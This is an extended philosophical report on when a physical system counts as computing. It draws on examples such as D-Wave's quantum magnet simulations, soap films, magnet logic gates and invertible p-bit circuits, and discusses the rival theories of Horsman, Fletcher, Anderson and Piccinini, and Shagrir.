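Horsman and colleagues begin with ordinary simulation. Suppose someone on Earth wants to know how long a one-metre pendulum would take to swing back and forth on the Moon. She describes the Moon pendulum with an equation in which the time is proportional to 1/√g, where g is the strength of gravity. She compares this with the description of a pendulum on Earth, where gravity is about six times stronger, and finds that the Moon pendulum takes 2.46 times as long. She then times a real pendulum on Earth at 2.01 seconds and multiplies to get 4.94 seconds. If she later takes the same pendulum to the Moon, it will have simulated itself. She related the two pendulums only through her descriptions of them, which is why Horsman and colleagues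 say that a simulator simulates a model of the other system and never the system itself.

Now suppose she wants to know about the pendulum in front of her, on Earth, so the conversion factor is 1. She still describes the pendulum, lets it swing and interprets the reading. She is either computing or carrying out part of an experiment, depending on how far she already trusts her theory. If nobody describes the pendulum, it swings but computes nothing. Horsman and colleagues argue similarly that a rock could compute itself only if it were its own computational entity, and that nothing suggests rocks represent anything.

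### Magnets that simulate magnets

The distinction between a machine that simulates something and one that merely behaves like it matters for D-Wave's best-known claim. The company used its annealers, chips whose qubits act like small quantum magnets, to simulate quantum magnets. King, Nocera and colleagues reported the result in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (2024), which the journal *Science* published in 2025 as "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation".

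Each run began with a strong field that put every qubit in a combination of up and down. The chip then weakened the field and strengthened the randomly chosen couplings between qubits. The main tests lasted only 7 or 20 billionths of a second, too short for the system to stay in its ground state, so it ended in different states on different runs. The task was to predict how often each state would appear according to the equations of quantum mechanics, not to find the ground state.

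For small problems they took both routes, calculating the correct statistics on supercomputers and comparing them with samples from the chip. Their main measure was the correlation error, which compares the chip's correlation between every pair of qubits with the calculated one. The correlation shows how strongly two qubits tend to point the same way or opposite ways. This error is almost exactly the ε in the diagram. On the largest problems they could check at both speeds, the chip's value for the overall magnetic order typically differed from the calculated one by about 1%.

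For larger problems, with up to 567 qubits, they had no correct answer to compare with, so they relied on the theory of phase transitions, which predicts how magnetic order changes with the size of the system and the length of the run. They estimated that the best conventional method they had tested would need millions of years on the Frontier supercomputer for each of the largest problems. The theory's prediction involves an exponent that depends on the general type of coupling pattern, not its details. In a later test on a three-dimensional pattern with up to 3,367 qubits, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on*, found an exponent of 2.80 ± 0.32. Earlier work had given 2.85.

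In Abstraction/Representation theory, the small runs were experiments and the large ones were computations, provided the tests justified trusting the chip. The exponent is weaker evidence than the small-scale comparison because it does not depend on the details of a problem. A chip could reproduce the exponent and still be wrong about particular pairs of qubits. So the exponent gives more reason to trust averages over many problems than to trust any one reading.

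The researchers wrote down a model, loaded its couplings into a chip full of quantum magnets and read the samples as predictions about the model. That makes it a simulation, even though a sceptic might say that the chip was only behaving as quantum magnets do. The evidence for the theory of the device had also improved since 2014, when Horsman and colleagues wrote that the simple theory of annealing had proved a poor guide to what D-Wave's machines could do, and that researchers were studying them as black boxes. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2014), in *When does a physical system quantum compute?*, called D-Wave's history an "object-lesson" in the trouble caused by having no definition of computing.

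Physicists soon disputed the claim that conventional computers could not match the chip. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, compressed the quantum state into a network of small blocks of numbers, one for each qubit, connected in the same pattern as the qubits. Their method was more accurate than the chip on two of the patterns and about as accurate on a third. For a run of fixed length, the computation needed grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. They also recovered the expected exponents, on systems of more than 300 qubits according to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026).

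King and colleagues answered that these simulations covered a small part of what the chip had done. The simulations left out the longest runs and the problems in which every coupling is exactly +1 or −1, where correlations spread fastest. They also omitted the pattern that links every site in one group to every site in another. The accuracy tests in three dimensions stopped at 54 qubits. Computing time can also be enormous even if it grows slowly. King and colleagues roughly estimated that the new method would need hundreds of thousands of years of processor time for one of their measurements on the largest problems.

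*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) further narrowed the gap between classical simulation and the chip. Wiersema had worked on the original D-Wave study. For problems small enough to check, his method came close to the chip's accuracy on all four patterns he studied, including the densely linked one. It took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, while the chip took seconds, and the largest problems still required far too much computation. He concludes that such results clarify the question of quantum advantage but do not settle it.

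But a faster conventional method would not show that the annealer had failed to compute, since a slow calculator still calculates. Conventional methods actually support the case that the annealer computes, because they supply the abstract route that was missing. For one densely linked 72-qubit problem with no exact answer available, Wiersema found that his simulation and the chip differed by about 7.6%. Since they reached their results in such different ways, the agreement is a reason to trust both.

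### Does computing depend on how well we understand the machine?

Suppose a D-Wave chip had run the same problem in the same way before and after physicists came to trust their theory of how it works. According to Abstraction/Representation theory, the physicists were experimenting on the chip before and computing with it afterwards, although nothing in the chip had changed. This view seems to confuse what the machine does with what we are entitled to say about it.

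The theory's defenders can accept this result because they regard computing as a kind of use. A plank across a stream doesn't change when engineers learn how much it can carry, but they can rely on it only afterwards. The analogy is limited, because people crossed streams on planks long before there were engineers, and we would still say they were using a bridge.

In *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, Fletcher (2018) objects that Horsman and colleagues require the user to have confidence in the theory of the device, yet say the user need not be conscious. It is unclear what confidence would be in a user such as an electronic circuit. He also sees no fact that determines how closely the two routes must agree, or even how to measure the difference between them. The film's 6.8 centimetres is close enough for planning a road but not for testing a formula to six decimal places.

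Most people who use calculators know nothing about transistors. Fletcher replies that the designers understand them, and that users belong to the same community and could in principle learn the theory. But if we found an alien machine, we would have to work out a theory of it before we could compute with it.

Users can also be wrong to trust a computer. Intel's Pentium chip became notorious for arithmetic errors caused by a design mistake. Fletcher thinks the theory can explain such errors, because the users relied on a theory of the chip that was false or that they applied in conditions where it doesn't hold, as when a chip overheats. But in his own version of the theory, unsuccessful computations are not computations at all. This is hard to accept, because a calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 seems to have computed badly, and if it hasn't computed, there is no computing error to explain.

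### Machines left running, and brains

Horsman and colleagues' account allows a server to compute overnight with nobody in the building. They call a laptop or server "open" because the entity that does the encoding and decoding is separate from the machine, and they say that this entity can be somewhere else. It could be the people who loaded the problem on Friday and will read the answer on Monday, or it could be another computer.

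An autopilot is a harder case. It takes readings from instruments and moves the aircraft's control surfaces, and nobody may ever look at the numbers in between. Its designers chose what the numbers stand for, so the encoding is clear, but the result goes to a motor rather than a reader. If the motor counts as decoding the result, it is hard to see why the valve in a toilet cistern, which closes when a float rises, does not decode the water level. If the motor does not count, the theory has to rely on the designers, who are absent when the autopilot runs.

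Brains seem to be a harder case, because nobody enters problems into them. Horsman and colleagues answer that the user can be part of the system. When a person uses a laptop, the representing happens in the person's brain, and a brain that uses some of its own parts to represent things would be a "closed" system that needs no outside user. For example, a memory circuit like Hopfield's would compute if other parts of the brain gave it a damaged pattern as a cue and then used the pattern it settled into as a memory. Neuroscientists would have to infer this use from how the parts work together. Interpreting the pattern as a memory themselves would not be enough, because a system that represents only when a human observer supplies the representation is not closed.

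### Fletcher's agents

Fletcher doubts that investigators have any general way to tell whether a system is representing something. We can tell that the student is encoding numbers because we know a good deal about students and assume that she intends to. We lack that kind of knowledge about other systems. Work by the theory's founders suggests that a process may involve representation if it could have happened in several physically different ways with the same abstract result. Fletcher replies that this leaves open which differences matter, and to whom.

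Without a clear test, he argues, we would again have to accept that rocks compute. If anything can count as a computational entity, a rock could be its own computational entity, and with a suitable encoding it could compute anything. Requiring a human user doesn't solve this by itself, because a person could choose an encoding that lets them read the solution to any problem off a rock.

Horsman and colleagues say that, for the person with the rock, all the work goes into finding the encoding, and the rock adds nothing. They compare the rock with a stopped clock. We can make a stopped clock show the right time by reinterpreting the position of its hands, but only if we have another clock to check. If a clock is five minutes slow, we can correct every reading by adding five minutes, and the clock still keeps track of the time. The engineer's film is like the slow clock, because drawing the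 towns to scale is easy and the film finds the junction.

Fletcher agrees that the rock does none of the computing but asks which part of the theory implies this. If the computing that went into an encoding counts against a device, then the computing that went into designing a laptop might count against the laptop. The best reply is probably that the theory requires a computer to be used for prediction. A laptop's designers do not need to know the sum that a customer will type next year, but the person with the rock has to solve each new problem before he can encode it.

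Fletcher's own remedy is to allow only agents to be computational entities. An agent can, at least in principle, understand the abstract problem and its encoding, observe the outcome of the physical process, and gather evidence about whether the theory of the device is right. It may use only encodings that it can directly grasp, which excludes the monstrous encodings that make rocks compute. The tolerance depends on the agent's purposes, so the engineer can accept 6.8 centimetres if it is close enough for his road. Fletcher counts humans as agents but not rocks, and he leaves the cases in between to cognitive science, including research on animals and artificial intelligence.

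The rule about encodings must be combined with the requirement for prediction, because anyone can understand the four labels that made the cooling magnet multiply 2 by 3.

Fletcher admits that his amendment makes it harder to count bacteria as their own computational entities, which Horsman and colleagues wanted to allow, because a bacterium does not understand abstract problems. He suggests that bacteria may not compute for themselves, and that biologists who describe them as computing are supplying the representation.

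## Can the physics alone settle whether a system computes?

If the physical facts alone settle the matter, a bacterium can compute without understanding any problem. Anderson and Piccinini's *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises a theory on which they do, the robust mapping account, set out in full in their 2024 book. Like Copeland and Chalmers, Anderson and Piccinini look for a match between physical and computational states, but they add a condition about how much information each physical state carries.

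The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions for a physical system to match a computation. Each value of each variable in the computation must have a physical state, in some part of the system, that stands for it. Whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the system must go from the physical state that stands for the first to the one that stands for the second. Each physical state must also carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for, a condition Anderson and Piccinini call physical-computational equivalence.

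### How much a temperature reveals

The sun-warmed rock with the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 fails because its temperature carries more information than its label. Suppose we know that the rock is at one of the four steps, but not which. If we learn that the label is 0, the rock could be at the first or third step, but if we learn that the temperature is T + 2, only one step is possible. The label therefore gives one bit of information and the temperature gives two. A real NOT gate wired back to itself doesn't have this problem, because the same voltage stands for 0 every time.

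Putnam's labels fail in the same way, since he put s1, s3, s5 and s7 under one label although each occurs in only one interval. In *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reviews the book and describes its use of the same reply against a later argument inspired by Chalmers. Campbell and Yang's description of the solar system also fails the condition, because the planets' exact positions give more information about the later digits than the present digits do.

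The cooling magnet is a harder case. Its four temperatures had four different labels, so knowing the temperature is equivalent to knowing the label. It still doesn't multiply 2 by 3, because the multiplication has two variables, the additions left to do and the total so far. Each needs its own states in some part of the system, and the magnet has only one temperature. But suppose we drop the total and keep the countdown, so that the magnet goes through 3, 2, 1, 0. In a room at 20 degrees, the band from 50 to 80 degrees can count as 3, from 35 to 50 as 2, from 27.5 to 35 as 1, and anything cooler as 0. The gap between the magnet and the room halves every hour. The magnet now seems to pass, because from anywhere in one band it will be in the next an hour later, and its exact temperature predicts the coming labels no better than its present label does.

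Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out limited pancomputationalism as well as the unlimited kind. The countdown is consistent with this conclusion, since one system that computes nothing is enough to refute the view that everything computes, but it suggests that many simple systems still compute something. In 2017 they wrote that the more modest pancomputationalist claims amount to little more than noticing a causal similarity between physical processes and the most primitive kinds of computing.

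Whether the marble passes also depends on the length of a step. If a step is long enough for the marble to reach the bottom of its bowl, a marble anywhere on the side is "working" now and "done" at the next step, so it passes because its exact position adds nothing. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the marble fails, because its position shows how many more steps it will spend "working" and the label doesn't. Once the length of a step is fixed, whether the marble computes is a matter of fact, but nothing about the marble singles out one length as the right one.

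### The tilt of a magnet

Anderson and Piccinini test their account on conventional and unconventional machines, including reversible computers, which can retrace their steps to recover their inputs. This report extends the account to the three-magnet gate and the soap film. The results below follow from Anderson and Piccinini's conditions, but they do not state these results themselves.

In the idealised gate, each magnet points straight up or straight down, so its label describes it completely. A real magnet leans a little, and heat makes the lean vary from moment to moment. Suppose z has settled at 0. We then know only that x and y are not both 1. If z's exact lean gave a clue to which of the three remaining cases holds, it would carry more information than the label.

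A single reading of z's angle would improve a guess about the inputs, but only very slightly. Flipping z would take 3 units of energy when both inputs are 0 but only 1 unit when one input is 1, so z is held more firmly in the first case and leans less. Suppose the magnet's material adds 2 units to the energy needed to point sideways. At T = 0.25, z then typically leans about 18 degrees when both inputs are 0 and about 21 degrees when one of them is 1.

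On a strict reading, then, no real gate would pass, not even the gates in a laptop, since their output voltages also vary a little with what is happening elsewhere on the chip. A workable version of the condition needs a tolerance, like the ε that Horsman and colleagues use. They let the user's purpose set it, which doesn't help someone who wants the physics alone to decide. The tolerance could instead depend on how the rest of the circuit responds to z, which it does only through the force that z exerts on the next magnet. A difference in lean that almost never changes where that magnet settles could then count as no difference.

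Settling helps the gate meet the condition. As a magnet relaxes, it loses energy to its surroundings, along with almost all traces of how it reached its present state. Once z has settled, its lean depends on the latest jostling and the present pull of x and y, and no longer on whether z started up or down. Those traces survive in the motion of the surrounding air, so the gate can meet the condition only if the air doesn't count as part of the gate.

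### Same pegs, different films

With three thin pegs, soap films that start in different shapes all end up the same. The pegs alone determine the final shape, however the film was dipped, so the film passes the test. It passes both on an engineer's desk and in a sink full of dishes, though Horsman and colleagues hold that the film in the sink computes nothing.

With four pegs at the corners of a square, a slight tilt of the plates as they leave the solution can decide which way the strut runs. Someone could often predict the strut's direction from the film's early shape, but not from the input to the computation, which specifies only the positions of the towns. The early film therefore carries up to one bit more information than the computational state it represents. With six pegs, the dip can also decide between networks of different lengths, so the early film can show whether the answer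 will be wrong.

Treating the film's settling as a random computation, whose rule gives each of the two networks a probability of one half, doesn't remove the extra bit. Wolpert and Korbel point out that a definition of computing is easy to extend to random procedures. But the result of a random procedure is still open at the start, whereas the film's early shape already largely determines which network forms.

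A better fix is to treat the film's early shape as part of the input. The film then carries out something like the local search described earlier, and each shape it takes gives about as much information as the matching state of the search. On this description the film computes a balanced network near the starting one, though the person who dips the plates has little control over where it starts.

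Warm magnets make better random computers than soap films. Jostling from their surroundings makes them flip, so we can predict at most the odds of a magnet's next flip from its current direction. A thermodynamic chip that draws random samples in this way could satisfy the condition for a random computation.

### Where the user comes back in

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims*, grade computational descriptions of physical systems by how much they require. A weak description matches only the system's states and steps. A robust description also matches the information. A strong description is robust and requires that an agent could use the system to carry out the computation. By these grades, calling the soap film on a square a machine for finding the shortest network is at best a weak description.

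Kersten grades the rival theories in the same way. Traditional mapping accounts accept weak descriptions, and so do semantic accounts, on which only processes that operate on representations are computations. He gives the robust grade to the mechanistic account, on which a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule. Ordinary electronic computers reach the strong grade.

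The Brains Blog's *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, an exchange between Anderson, Piccinini and the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, explains what usability involves. There must be a plan that would let agents use the system to compute reliably "for inputs of their choosing". The system must also do all the computing itself, with none done by whatever encodes the inputs, reads the outputs or controls the run.

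The cold three-magnet gate meets this standard, because an engineer can set x and y to any values and read z. The film does not meet it when the task is to find the shortest network in a hundred dips, because a person with a ruler compares the lengths. In the optical machine that Sevenants and colleagues built, the lamp and camera alone do not meet it, because a digital processor calculates how each spot affects the others. The whole apparatus, including the processor, could meet it.

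An agent plays a much smaller part in Anderson and Piccinini's account than in Abstraction/Representation theory. Horsman and colleagues require somebody to use the system, while a strong description requires only that somebody could use it, and a system can compute without reaching the strong grade. Miłkowski worried about a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to manage. In their reply on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini agree that such a mechanism would be unusable but say it would still compute if it satisfied a robust description. Kersten at one point lists usability among the minimum requirements, which is stricter than the account Anderson and Piccinini defend.

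Anderson and Piccinini move usability to the strong grade, a change from Piccinini's earlier view. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?* on The Brains Blog, Piccinini says that his mechanistic account has usability built in, because a process must be usable to serve an organism's goals. Schmitz, in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, objects that this earlier requirement is circular. It counts only processes that someone could physically construct, but to know what people can construct, we must already know which physical processes they can carry out to construct it. Anderson and Piccinini's change confines this problem to the strong grade.

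### One machine, any program

Wolpert and Korbel start from systems such as brains and cells, for which nobody has supplied a mapping. They sort a system's physical states into non-overlapping groups, one for each state of an abstract machine. By their definition, the system carries out the machine's computation if every physical state in each group evolves into the group for the machine's next state. We can then find the machine's next state by letting any physical state in the present group evolve and seeing which group it ends up in.

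They also sketch a proof that some systems can carry out infinitely many computations. It relies on universal Turing machines, which take a program and some data and produce the output that the program would give for that data. Some natural systems can, in principle, work as universal machines. Such a system has a starting state for each pair of program and data, and a later state for each output. If we use only the starting states that contain a program for doubling numbers, and let the state for "doubling program, 7" stand for 7, the system goes from the state for 7 to the state for 14, so under this encoding it doubles numbers. If we let the state for "squaring program, 7" stand for 7 instead, the system squares them. There are infinitely many programs, so the system can carry out infinitely many computations.

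This is a weaker objection than it may seem to the view that physics settles the question. The doubling run and the squaring run begin in different physical states, so the proof shows that one system can do many different things, as a laptop can, and not that a single run doubles and squares at once. The sketch also leaves out the steps between the start and the finish, although Wolpert and Korbel say that the result can, with more work, cover them.

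Their more general claim, that many systems have infinitely many possible decodings, is harder to dismiss because it also covers systems that are not universal. They ask how anyone could single out one of the resulting computations as "the" computation, and admit that the question is ill-posed.

Anderson and Piccinini can accept much of this. In their reply to *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, they deny that a physical system has only one computational description. A robust computation can contain simpler robust ones, and a physical detail irrelevant to one computation may matter to another. For example, the 32-magnet circuit that adds four-digit binary numbers also contains a smaller circuit that adds just their last digits. On this view the physics determines a list of computations, and people choose the one that interests them. The list may still be longer than Anderson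 and Piccinini would like, since letting up stand for 0 turns the AND gate into an OR gate without changing the information.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, thinks the search for a list is a mistake. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, in which one pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel says that a system computes only relative to a labelling scheme, which comes from the problem a scientist or engineer is working on. Once the scheme is fixed, whether a circuit computes AND is an empirical question.

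He accepts that his view may occasionally lead scientists to talk past each other. A labelling scheme suited to chips might group states by voltage, while one suited to brains might also group them by chemistry. If neither scheme applies to the other kind of system, neither kind of system computes by the other's standard.

Anderson and Piccinini compare unlimited pancomputationalism to the idea that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could carve from it. They agree that a pile of cards has many correct counts, but each comes from a real division of the pile into parts. They argue that Putnam's labels capture nothing about how the rock is organised or how it changes. Both sides accept that one system can have many true descriptions, and that each description is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. They disagree about whether physics rules out some labels before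 anyone has asked a question.

### Hidden work and short rules

Any theory based on mappings has to stop people from hiding the computation in the mapping. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting how long a computer would need to encode and decode. In the simplest version, that time must be polynomial in the size of the problem. If P ≠ NP, nobody could then pass off a lump of metal as a solver of NP-hard problems by working out the answers while choosing the labels. But anyone could still label the cooling magnet with the steps of a multiplication, because a computer can multiply in polynomial time. Anderson and Piccinini's ban on outside help is stricter, but it applies only at the strong grade.

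Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, considers the length of the mapping, not the time it takes. For him, an interpretation matches a system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to things that someone could do to the system. It must also get right what would have happened with other inputs. Among rival interpretations, he prefers the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

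Judging a labeling rule by its length works well on the extreme cases, because hiding a computation in the labels makes the rule longer. The rule "up is 1 and down is 0" covers every run of the three-magnet gate. A rule that interprets a cooling magnet as replaying a game of chess has to list the moves, so it is about as long as a record of the game.

Simplicity is a less decisive criterion for small systems. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. The choice of language can matter more than the difference between two short rules. Simplicity also has to be weighed against how much an interpretation captures. The shortest rule gives every physical state the same label, which makes the gate, the rock and the film all machines with a single state. So simplicity is more useful for choosing between two serious interpretations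 than for deciding whether a system computes.

In *Physical Computing*, Dehghani and Caterina (2023) use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. On the physical side, the objects are physical systems and the arrows are processes that turn one into another. On the abstract side, the objects are kinds of data and the arrows are programs. A functor translates one side into the other and preserves sequence, so two processes in a row become two programs in a row. Dehghani and Caterina define a physical computation as a pair of functors, one in each direction, that undo each other.

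The strict definition excludes the rock, because T and T + 2 both translate to 0, and 0 can translate back to only one of them. But it also excludes too much. Three magnets and a circuit of transistors can both be AND gates, and AND cannot translate back to both. To allow different devices to perform the same computation, Dehghani and Caterina offer a looser version, in which the two functors only have to form an adjoint pair.

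The looser version again counts the rock as computing. An adjoint pair requires that the ways of getting from one object to another correspond one to one on the two sides, once the functors have translated the objects. Take the rock's four temperatures as the physical objects, and encode both 0 and 1 as the last temperature, T + 3. The rock has exactly one way to get from any of its temperatures to T + 3, which is to warm up, or to stay put if it is already there. The NOT gate has exactly one way to get from either of its states to itself or the other, because two NOTs cancel out. The ways therefore correspond one to one, and the rock qualifies as a NOT gate. The framework describes clearly how computations combine, but it needs a further restriction like Anderson and Piccinini's to exclude the rock.

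Dehghani and Caterina also suggest that physical processes can take the place of the user. In their view, an electron's spin is not a computing device by itself, but becomes part of one when larger processes write a value into it and read the value out. If the outcome of one process drives another, the two together can form a computer with no person involved. By this standard, a gate whose output feeds another gate would count as computing, but a soap film that settles in a sink and bursts would not.

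### Computing that nobody uses

Kersten calls the book a clear triumph, but he asks whether the robust mapping account makes Piccinini's own mechanistic account obsolete. He also thinks the book neglects how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models, because it focuses mostly on engineering and metaphysics.

Anderson and Piccinini had answered the first worry in 2024, when the philosopher Danielle Williams objected that they offered one theory for artefacts and another for brains. They replied on The Brains Blog that the theories work together. The robust mapping account determines whether a system carries out a computation at all, and the mechanistic account adds the requirement that doing so is the system's function. A pocket calculator meets both standards, while the three-peg film in the sink meets only the first. This answers Kersten's question about obsolescence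 but leaves two senses of "computer", and it may matter a great deal which one a theory of the brain needs.

In answer to Curtis-Trudel, they say that drawing the line between systems that compute and systems that scientists merely model on a computer is part of science. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that neuroscientists draw the line in the same place as physical-computational equivalence, and Kersten complains that they make little effort in the book to find out.

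Someone who accepts the account must also accept that some computing happens without anyone noticing. The Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* (2026) describes a chemical reaction as a computer whose inputs are the starting amounts and whose outputs are the amounts left when the reaction stops. Suppose each molecule of A combines with one molecule of B to make one molecule of C. A reaction that starts with 300 molecules of A and 500 of B stops with 300 of C, so its output is the smaller of the two inputs. The paths of the molecules affect how long this takes but not the final count, so the reaction seems to meet all three conditions, whether it happens in a test tube or in a puddle.

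Three grains of magnetic mineral in a cooling lava flow might, by chance, have the couplings of the AND gate. By Anderson and Piccinini's conditions, they would be an AND gate even before anyone knew what AND means. Horsman and colleagues would call them at most a potential computer. A defender of the physical view can reply that water had a boiling point before anyone owned a thermometer. Searle would still ask why equality of information should make the grains compute, rather than just making them easy to use as a computer. Physics cannot settle this, because the question is what "compute" should mean. Defenders of the robust mapping account can at best persuade people that its meaning is the most useful one.

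## If a settling system computes, which function does it compute?

People who agree that the three magnets compute could still disagree about what they compute. Calling them an AND gate requires choosing which direction of a magnet counts as 1 and which magnets are the inputs, and the energy function does not determine either choice.

### Turning AND into OR

Suppose one engineer reads up as 1 and down as 0, and a second engineer reads the same magnets the other way round. The four lowest-energy states then give two truth tables:

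| x | y | z | Inputs and output if up is 1 | Inputs and output if up is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| down | up | down | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| up | down | down | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| up | up | up | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both engineers have read the magnets correctly, but the first has an AND gate and the second has an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

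The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950, according to *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf 2021). AND and OR are duals: swapping every 0 and 1 in one's truth table gives the other's. NOT is its own dual, so relabelling a NOT gate in this way doesn't change which function it computes. The same is true of any circuit made entirely of parts that are their own duals.

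Flipping every magnet doesn't change the energy of the couplings, because pairs that agreed still agree. Only a magnetic field gives up and down different energies. A gate built from couplings alone therefore computes the same function when the labels for up and down are swapped. For example, a magnet coupled equally to three others settles in the direction that most of them point, whichever way the directions are labelled. The AND gate needs fields, so swapping the labels changes its function.

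Relabelling has odder effects on larger circuits. Suppose a circuit adds two four-digit binary numbers and gives a five-digit result. Given 12 and 10, it settles at 22. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, 12 (1100) becomes 3 (0011), 10 (1010) becomes 5 (0101) and 22 (10110) becomes 9 (01001). Under the new labels, the circuit returns 9 when given 3 and 5, and it always returns one more than the sum.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir give the example of an adding machine in which each number x stands for 2 to the power x. The machine then multiplies, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules work this way. The user puts two lengths end to end, and the scales are marked so that adding the lengths multiplies the numbers.

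They distinguish this from uncertainty about which physical states to group together. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) describes a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. The device is an AND gate if the middle level counts as 0 along with the low one, and an OR gate if it counts as 1 along with the high one. High means 1 and low means 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping labels.

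On a strict reading, both groupings would fail Anderson and Piccinini's condition about information. In the AND grouping, a low output reveals that both inputs were low, while the label 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. In the OR grouping, a high output likewise reveals more than its label does. Only the full three-level table meets the condition. But the condition gives no reason to favor either of the two engineers with the magnets, since up and down carry the same information whichever we call 1.

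### Running the gate backwards

So far someone has held x and y fixed and let z settle. Suppose they instead hold z at 1 and let x and y settle. The only state with an energy of 0 is then x = y = 1, and at T = 0.25 the magnets spend about 96% of their time in it. If someone holds z at 0, three states tie for the lowest energy, and x and y move among (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), spending about a third of their time in each.

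They can also hold the magnets at x = 0 and z = 1, which matches no row of the AND table. The energy then cannot fall below 1, and y settles at 1.

The energy function therefore determines a relation, which is a set of combinations of x, y and z that go together. This relation is the function AND when x and y are the inputs and z is the output, but it isn't a function when z is the input, because z = 0 goes with three different pairs of values for x and y.

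Camsari, Faria and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic p-bits for Invertible Logic*, used this to design circuits. They simulated gates made of tiny magnets so unstable that heat constantly flips them. One of their AND gates has the same energies as our three magnets, apart from a scale factor and an added constant. When they held its output at 1, both inputs went to 1. When they held it at 0, the inputs spent about equal time in each of the three pairs that give 0. In a larger version of the gate, reversing the field on a single extra element turned AND into OR. This changes the truth table in the same way as leaving the device alone and swapping the labels.

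They also combined AND gates and adders into a circuit that multiplies two numbers from 0 to 3. When they held the product at 9, both inputs settled at 3. 9 × 1 never appeared, because 9 does not fit into two binary digits. When they held the product at 6, the inputs switched between 2 × 3 and 3 × 2.

Others have taken the idea beyond simulated magnets. *Hardware emulation of stochastic p-bits for invertible logic* (2017) describes a four-bit adder that returns 23 when given 10 and 13. With the sum held at 23, it goes through all eight pairs of four-bit numbers that produce that sum. *Efficient CMOS Invertible Logic Using Stochastic Computing* (2026) reports measurements from a factoring chip, as well as a simulation with the product held at 55.

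Large circuits of this kind do not run equally well in both directions. Camsari and colleagues found that when the links between the parts of a 32-digit adder worked both ways, sudden cooling left it full of errors. When the carry digits could influence only the next part of the adder, it was right in all 1,000 trials. This one-way adder could still subtract, but it failed when they fixed only the 16 most significant digits of all three numbers. No energy function can describe a one-way link, because a coupling in an energy function always acts on both magnets.

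The factoring circuit also had one-way links from the adders back to the AND gates, because the influence had to run from the product to the factors. Its wiring already favoured factoring, so it wasn't quite a multiplier run backwards. An ordinary transistor gate works in only one direction, and its physics determines which terminal is the output. With the three magnets, which ones serve as outputs depends on which are held still.

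### Letting meaning decide

According to Shagrir, which function a device computes depends on what its states represent. He defends a version of the semantic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". Shagrir accepts that the gate with three voltage levels implements both AND and OR, whatever anyone thinks of it. But he argues that scientists who classify the gate by what it computes usually count only one of these functions, depending on its task, so something must select that function.

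Suppose the gate sorts fruit. If the low output level stands for apples and the other two levels stand for oranges, it computes OR. If the low and middle levels stand for apples and the high level stands for oranges, it computes AND. Shagrir thinks that replacing apples and oranges with red and green makes no difference, because the function depends on which states share a meaning.

This helps with grouping but not with the three magnets, where up and down differ in meaning from each other under both labellings. It does not separate multiplying from factoring either, because the same magnets stand for 2, 3 and 6 in both. Shagrir assumes that a computing system has inputs and outputs, so something other than meaning has to determine which is which.

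One objection is that what the magnets stand for has no effect on how the device behaves. The magnet z flips because of the pulls on it, whatever it stands for. Shagrir agrees, but replies that what makes z flip is a separate question from what makes the flip part of an AND computation.

Piccinini raises a more fundamental objection. Some philosophers hope to explain how brain states represent things partly by the computations that brains perform. This explanation is circular if a system must already represent something in order to compute. Shagrir replies that such a theory can avoid the circle if it also explains representation in terms that do not presuppose minds or meaning. He doubts that scientists expect computation alone to provide this explanation. His position is consistent, but it makes the theory of computation depend on a theory of representation, and Fresco and colleagues point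 out that the nature of representation is much disputed.

### Representing only numbers

Egan thinks that the states of a computing system represent something mathematical. Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* uses the example of David Marr's theory of vision, in which part of the visual system takes the light intensity at each point of an image and calculates how quickly it changes from point to point. A theorist maps physical states, perhaps patterns of firing neurons, to the function's input and output numbers. Saying that the states represent those numbers adds nothing to the claim that the system computes the function. Egan regards further claims, such as that a state represents the edge of a table, as a gloss on the theory.

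Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that the mathematical contents are no more fixed than the everyday ones. Adapted to magnets, his example places the gate between two pressure sensors and a mechanical arm. In one set-up, pressing a sensor pushes its magnet up, and the arm moves when z is up. The arm then moves only if both sensors are pressed, and AND explains its behaviour. In the other, pressing a sensor pushes its magnet down, and the arm moves when z is down. Pressing either sensor is then enough to move the arm, and OR explains its behaviour. The gate is identical in both set-ups, and Shagrir concludes that what its states represent, such as pressure on the left side, determines which function it computes.

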